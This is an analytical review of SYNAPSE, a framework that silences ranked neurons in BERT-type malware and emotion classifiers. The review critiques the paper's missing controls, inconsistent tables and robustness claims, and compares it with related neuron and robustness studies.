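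The size of the critical set is less informative about random faults. If each neuron has a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that three particular neurons all fail is one in a million, and for 28 neurons it is practically zero. The loss of other neurons would damage the model long before that happened. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, switching off about 1% of neurons at random lowered accuracy on general knowledge by more than 20 points. To assess random faults, a developer would learn more from plotting accuracy against the share of neurons removed than from counting critical neurons.

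## SYNAPSE, a framework built to overcome these limits

SYNAPSE also switches neurons off, but in small text classifiers and in an order set by a linear probe. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues compare it with seven earlier works: the sentiment neuron study, representation erasure, two studies that rank neurons with linguistic classifiers, the NeuroX toolkit, a study of shared neurons in translation models, and a 2024 search for task-specific neurons. Their three criticisms apply to different works: the sentiment neuron study is mainly descriptive, the linguistic rankings depend on their labels, and the translation study trained 18 models. The paper cites no work on neuron coverage or on the critical neurons of large language models, the two approaches to which these criticisms apply least.

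### From a summary vector to a ranked list

BERT and similar models place a special token, CLS, at the start of every input, and a classifier uses its final vector as a summary of the whole text. SYNAPSE records the CLS vector after every layer, which gives 9,216 neurons in the 12-layer models and 4,608 in the six-layer DistilBERT. Recording every token would take far more time and storage, especially for long inputs.

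A linear probe then learns to predict the label from these values. As in Linguistic Correlation Analysis, a neuron's importance for a class is the absolute value of its weight for that class. Its overall importance is the sum across classes. Here are invented weights for three neurons and three of the classes in the malware experiments.

| Neuron | Bashlite | Normal | TheTick | Overall importance |
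|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The overall order is B, A, C, but the order for Bashlite is A, C, B. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues describe the top neurons for a class as its "most vocal supporters". Because the ranking ignores signs, it also includes neurons like C, which count against the class when they are active. Silencing C could make the model more likely to predict "Bashlite".

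The researcher chooses what share of neurons to silence. In a 12-layer model, 50% means the top 4,608. Code called a forward hook sets these neurons to zero while the model processes an input, and removing the hook restores the original model. The result is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

The paper describes this average as macro F1, which counts all classes equally, but its tables report weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its number of inputs. The two can differ a lot. If a model has an F1 of 1 on a class with 40 inputs and 0 on a class with 10, its macro F1 is 0.5 and its weighted F1 is 0.8.

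### Silencing four malware classifiers

The malware task comes from *Transfer Learning in Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Malware Detection* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024). They used recordings of the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) on a small computer that monitors radio signals. The computer was either running normally or infected with one of four malicious programs (Bashlite, Bdvl, RansomwarePoC or TheTick). They fine-tuned language models to read the call names in order and identify which of these five states the computer was in.

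In SYNAPSE's tests, the intact models had weighted F1 scores of 0.683 (BERT), 0.608 (DistilBERT), 0.831 (BigBird) and 0.852 (Longformer). Much of the difference probably comes from input length. BERT and DistilBERT take in 512 tokens at a time, compared with 4,096 for BigBird and Longformer. The computer makes about 2,300 calls per second, so 512 tokens cover only a fraction of a second, during which the malware may do nothing.

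Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues silenced between 5% and 95% of each model's neurons, starting with the highest-ranked. BigBird's F1 declined gradually, reaching about 0.5 when half of its neurons were silenced. This was still much better than chance, although they compare it to a coin flip, because random guessing among five equally common classes would be right only 20% of the time. They conclude from results like this that the models spread task information over broad, overlapping sets of neurons.

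Silencing the neurons ranked highest for a single class gave much less even results. For class 2, F1 was 0.730 in DistilBERT and 0.588 in Longformer, but zero in BERT and BigBird. BERT scored 0.923 on class 3 and 0.167 on class 0 after the same treatment. In one set of curves, silencing the top 40% of neurons for TheTick reduced that class's F1 to zero and barely affected the other classes. An attacker who could do this would hide one malicious program while the detector still appeared to work.

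The table of per-class scores omits the intact models' scores, so it can't show how much silencing lowered each one. A score of 0.167 is a collapse if the intact model scored 0.9, but not if it scored 0.2. Some classes may have had scores that low before silencing. Even the best model of Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, BigBird, recognized only 60% of TheTick recordings and mistook 35% for normal activity.

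The paper attributes the class-specific drops to "relatively small subsets of neurons", which is hard to reconcile with its overall conclusion that information is spread widely. In a 12-layer model, the 40% of neurons behind the TheTick result would number 3,686, which is not a small subset.

### What a gradual decline can show

The experiments lack a random control. Suppose silencing the top-ranked half of a model's neurons lowers F1 from 0.83 to 0.5. If silencing a random half leaves F1 at 0.8, the ranking has found neurons that matter more than most. If it also lowers F1 to 0.5, the ranking is no better than chance, and the gradual curve shows only how performance falls as a model loses more neurons.

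Earlier work on the same kind of neuron gives a reason for doubt. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two positions in BERT base's layer outputs, 308 and 381, with unusually large normalization weights. After fine-tuning the model on standard language tasks, they disabled both positions in every layer, a total of 24 of the 9,216 layer outputs, or 0.26%. Performance fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. Sentiment accuracy, for example, dropped from 92.5% to 71.7%. Disabling random pairs of positions changed the results by about one point at most, averaged over 1,000 pairs.

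Most pairs of positions in BERT are therefore redundant, but this one is not. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two positions before fine-tuning, performance fell by at most 2.9 points. The model can thus learn to do without them during fine-tuning, but a classifier that has already been fine-tuned can't adapt to their loss without further training.

SYNAPSE might rank such neurons too low because a probe's weights depend on the size of the activations. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 10 between two classes and another's differs by 0.5. To move the probe's score by 2, the first needs a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 4, so the second ranks far higher unless the researcher first puts all activations on the same scale. Silencing neurons from the top of that list could produce a gentle curve even if a few low-ranked neurons were indispensable.

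A random control would help but wouldn't establish what the neurons do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model depended on them being active but apparently didn't use them to distinguish Paris from Stockholm. SYNAPSE's class-specific neurons could be similar, and replacing their values with those from inputs of other classes could test this.

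Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues also suggest that silencing reveals "failure budgets", the amount of ablation a model can take before it fails. Like the count of critical neurons, any such budget depends on the order in which neurons are silenced. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of several 12-neuron groups by copying in activations from a related question. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying in the full group changed the answer in ten of 11 cases. One or two neurons were enough in seven of those ten. Seven of the ten, not necessarily the same seven, had two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer alone. A search that only adds neurons in ranked order would not find these separate subsets.

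### Disturbing the models in other ways

SYNAPSE also includes several attacks that don't silence neurons. The table shows weighted F1 for the malware classifiers under five of them.

| Intervention | BERT | DistilBERT | BigBird | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.608 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| FGSM at its strongest setting | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.481 | 0.541 |
| Strong random noise on the input | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.831 | 0.034 |
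| Noise on the top 60% of neurons | 0.742 | 0.581 | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| Constant added to one class's score | 0.687 | 0.590 | 0.705 | 0.634 |
| Output weights pushed toward one class | 0.683 | 0.415 | 0.313 | 0.807 |

FGSM here shifts the token embeddings instead of pixels. The last two attacks tamper with the output stage, where the classifier turns its final CLS vector into one score per class.

The ranking of the models changes from row to row. Longformer has the highest F1 under FGSM and the weight attack, but the lowest under random input noise. BigBird did best under neuron noise, but the weight attack made it assign 76% of all inputs to the target class. Longformer kept most of its performance under the weight attack, but adding a constant to one class's score made it assign 52% of inputs to that class. A developer could make almost any of these models look robust by choosing which row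 to report.

BERT's F1 rose from 0.683 to 0.742 when noise disturbed its most important neurons, which more likely reflects a small test set than an improvement. The paper says that DistilBERT had the largest drop under this noise, but DistilBERT's F1 fell by only 0.027, while Longformer's fell by 0.107.

To see whether the results extend beyond malware, Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues applied the framework to a public BERT model that recognizes emotions in short texts. They reduced its 28 categories to six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Silencing 60% of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.860 to 0.300. The best run of class-specific silencing raised it to 0.882. They suggest that silencing may have removed redundant neurons or misleading correlations. The gain could also be due to chance, since it is only 0.022 and they report the best of several runs.

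The effect of tampering with the emotion model's output weights depended heavily on the settings. One version lowered F1 to 0.788, while a stronger one that also suppressed a competing class lowered it to 0.492. Changing only the constants added to the class scores left F1 at 0.865. The settings differ from those in the malware tests, so the results can be compared only broadly. In both domains, removing many neurons seriously harmed performance, and small changes to the output stage could redirect predictions.

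### Checking the tables

The results fit an emotion test set of 60 inputs, ten per emotion. The first weight attack moved eight inputs to the target class, which the table gives as 16%. This is eight of the 50 inputs that belong to other emotions. The stronger attack led the model to assign 65% of all inputs to the target class, which is 39 of 60. A total of 50 would not fit, because 65% of 50 is 32.5.

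Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 0.02, so the malware test sets probably had 50 inputs each. At 83% accuracy on 50 inputs, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way. BigBird and Longformer, whose baseline accuracies differ by two points, are therefore indistinguishable on these tests.

The researchers may not have tested the models on the same inputs. They added a constant to the score of class 3 and reported the share of inputs from other classes that ended up in that class. With 50 inputs, BigBird's 28.13% can only be 9 of 32 and DistilBERT's 6.82% can only be 3 of 44, which leaves 18 inputs in class 3 for BigBird and six for DistilBERT. Either the samples differed or the class numbers mean different things in different models, and both would make the comparison less fair.

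Other figures conflict with one another:

- BigBird's baseline is 0.8306 in the table of intact models but 0.8516, which is Longformer's score, beside the plot of its silencing results.
- The FGSM table has a column for the change from baseline, with a value of −23.1% for BERT. Going from 0.6834 to 0.3015 is a loss of 55.9%. The other three values are also far too small for the strongest attack and closer to the losses under the weakest one.
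- BERT and DistilBERT have identical scores at every level of random input noise, and at the two lower levels those scores equal DistilBERT's baseline.
- BigBird's score in the same table never changes, but the accompanying plot shows it losing more than half of its performance at high noise.

The main findings may still be right despite these problems, but small differences between the models deserve little weight, and the rows on random input noise can't be used until somebody reruns those tests.

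### Silencing against an input attack

The FGSM scores can be used to check roughly whether silencing reveals anything about input robustness. Relative to each model's baseline, the strongest FGSM attack lowered F1 by 55.9% for BERT, 53.9% for DistilBERT, 42.0% for BigBird and 36.5% for Longformer. These percentages are calculated from the scores rather than taken from the faulty column.

Now order the same models by the share of F1 they lose when 95% of their neurons are silenced. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

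1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is 4, and the squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108 / 60 = −0.8. Swapping two neighboring models in one ranking would make the two rankings exact opposites. Models that lost the most under the input attack tended to lose the least under silencing, so a developer who used silencing to pick the model most resistant to FGSM would probably have picked badly.

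Four models can illustrate this point but are too few to prove it. Of the 24 possible rankings of four models, four give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so chance would produce such a result one time in six. The correlation is also only −0.4 if the losses are measured in F1 points instead of as shares of the baseline.

The negative sign might also reflect how good the intact models were, rather than an opposition between two kinds of robustness. If losing 95% of their neurons left all four models with the same low F1, the models with the highest baselines would have lost the most. With equal final scores, the two formulas give exactly −0.8 for shares and −0.4 for points.

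FGSM also changes inputs in an unusual way. It moves embeddings to positions that may not correspond to any real token, whereas an actual attacker would insert, remove or reorder system calls. The experiments include no edited recordings or misspelled texts, so even a strong positive correlation would not have shown whether the link holds for ordinary input changes.

Other neuron-level measures may test robustness better than silencing, which always sets a neuron's output to zero. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) measures how far a neuron's output can change before the model's classification changes, and reports that this sensitivity is related to how easily adversarial inputs fool the model.

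### SYNAPSE and the three criticisms

SYNAPSE goes beyond describing neurons by intervening on them and measuring how the model's answers change. It doesn't retrain the model. However, its first step is to train a probe, although Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues call the framework "training-free". Each new model needs its own probe, and each new task also needs labeled examples, as with NeuroX. Each analysis is therefore still tied to one task, and the silencing curves for malware and for emotions come from different labels, rankings and sets of classes.

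The probe can also fail, as it did for DistilBERT, where it gave every neuron an importance of zero. This appears in the paper's note on why one of the weight attacks has no DistilBERT result. But a ranking in which all neurons tie can't identify the top 5% or the top 95%, so DistilBERT's silencing scores must come from an arbitrary order, such as the neurons' positions in the file. Its apparent resilience on class 2 is therefore not evidence about important neurons. An automated test would need to detect this failure and stop.

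SYNAPSE also cannot be applied unchanged to most current language models, which generate text one token at a time and have no CLS token. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues had also trained GPT-2 and Mistral on the malware task, with F1 scores of 0.681 and 0.624, but SYNAPSE covers only the BERT-type models. A researcher could use the last token of the input instead, since it is the only one in such models that can draw on the whole input. That would be a new version of the method, and its scores would need their own validation.

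Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The CLS vector leaves out what happens at individual tokens, a linear probe assumes the classes are roughly linearly separable, and another way of ranking neurons could change the results. They also say the evaluation needs more datasets and architectures. To match the effect of a simple input disturbance, they often had to silence a large share of neurons. They see this as evidence of robustness to ablation, but it also shows that a model can tolerate heavy ablation and still be vulnerable to small changes in its input.

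### When measures disagree

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that the shifting order of SYNAPSE's models is a common problem. The study altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. It measured output divergence (the share of the generated text that changes) and negative log-likelihood (the logarithm of perplexity). The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 at the highest rate of change, 50%. On clean text, that model's negative log-likelihood is 3.9.

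| Change | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.85 | 7.0 |
| Random tokens | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| Random words | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Synonyms | 0.54 | 6.1 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.51 | 6.9 |

Random characters are the most harmful change by the first measure, and random tokens are the most harmful by the second. Part of the second result may be unavoidable, because no model can predict random tokens well.

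Comparing the robustness of different models is even harder because the ranking depends on the measure. When 5% of tokens were random, the GPT-2 models had a negative log-likelihood 0.438 higher than the Qwen models, but the gap on clean text was already 0.592. The random tokens had therefore raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood by 0.154 less, so GPT-2 seemed less robust when judged by the final score but more robust when judged by the increase. At a rate of 30%, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood still rose less than Qwen's, but the geometry of its activations changed more. Chan and colleagues conclude that robustness claims based on a single measure can mislead. They used one dataset and two model families with different tokenizers, so these rankings may not hold elsewhere.

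SALMAN avoids single neurons altogether. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, represent each input as one vector at the model's first layer and another at its last. They link inputs that are close together and ask whether the model preserves the distances between them. For two neighboring inputs, let γ be their distance at the last layer divided by their distance at the first. An input's score is

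average over its neighbors of (γ³ + 1/γ³)

If the model leaves a distance unchanged, γ is 1 and the pair contributes 2, the lowest possible value. If the model doubles or halves the distance, the pair contributes 8.125. An input therefore scores high when the model exaggerates small differences around it or erases large ones. The calculation requires a collection of inputs but no labels, probe or adversarial examples, and it works on BERT and Llama models.

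To test the score, Cheng and colleagues took the 1% of inputs with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest, and applied equally large edits to both groups. They compared the model's sentence vectors before and after the edits using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction. For BERT on film reviews, the similarity was 0.991 for the low-scoring inputs and 0.871 for the high-scoring ones. For Llama 2 7B, it was 0.987 and 0.916. A simpler ranking based on vector size didn't work on GPT-2. On film reviews, the inputs it ranked as robust moved slightly more than the others.

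SYNAPSE lacks this kind of check, which compares a score calculated on unaltered inputs with what happens when the inputs change. However, the check covers only the extremes of the ranking, and a shift in a sentence vector doesn't necessarily mean the model's answer is wrong. SALMAN also ranks inputs within one model. To compare whole models after further training, Cheng and colleagues used a different robustness measure that does require altered texts.

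### A procedure others can rerun

SYNAPSE's most reusable part is its experimental routine. The hooks leave the model's weights unchanged, and the changes to the output weights are temporary. The procedure records which neurons it altered in each layer and checks that the original performance returns afterwards. The code is public, and the experiments ran on a desktop-class Apple chip with 24 GB of memory. Another researcher can therefore use the same code to repeat a run, replace the probe with a different ranking, or silence random neurons.

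The recorded neuron lists could also be used to test repeatability, by training the probe on several samples and measuring how much the lists overlap. The paper doesn't report such a test. Larger test sets should be possible too, since the malware dataset contains more than a terabyte of recordings. With 1,000 inputs instead of 50, the margin of error around an accuracy of 83% would shrink from ten points to a little over two.
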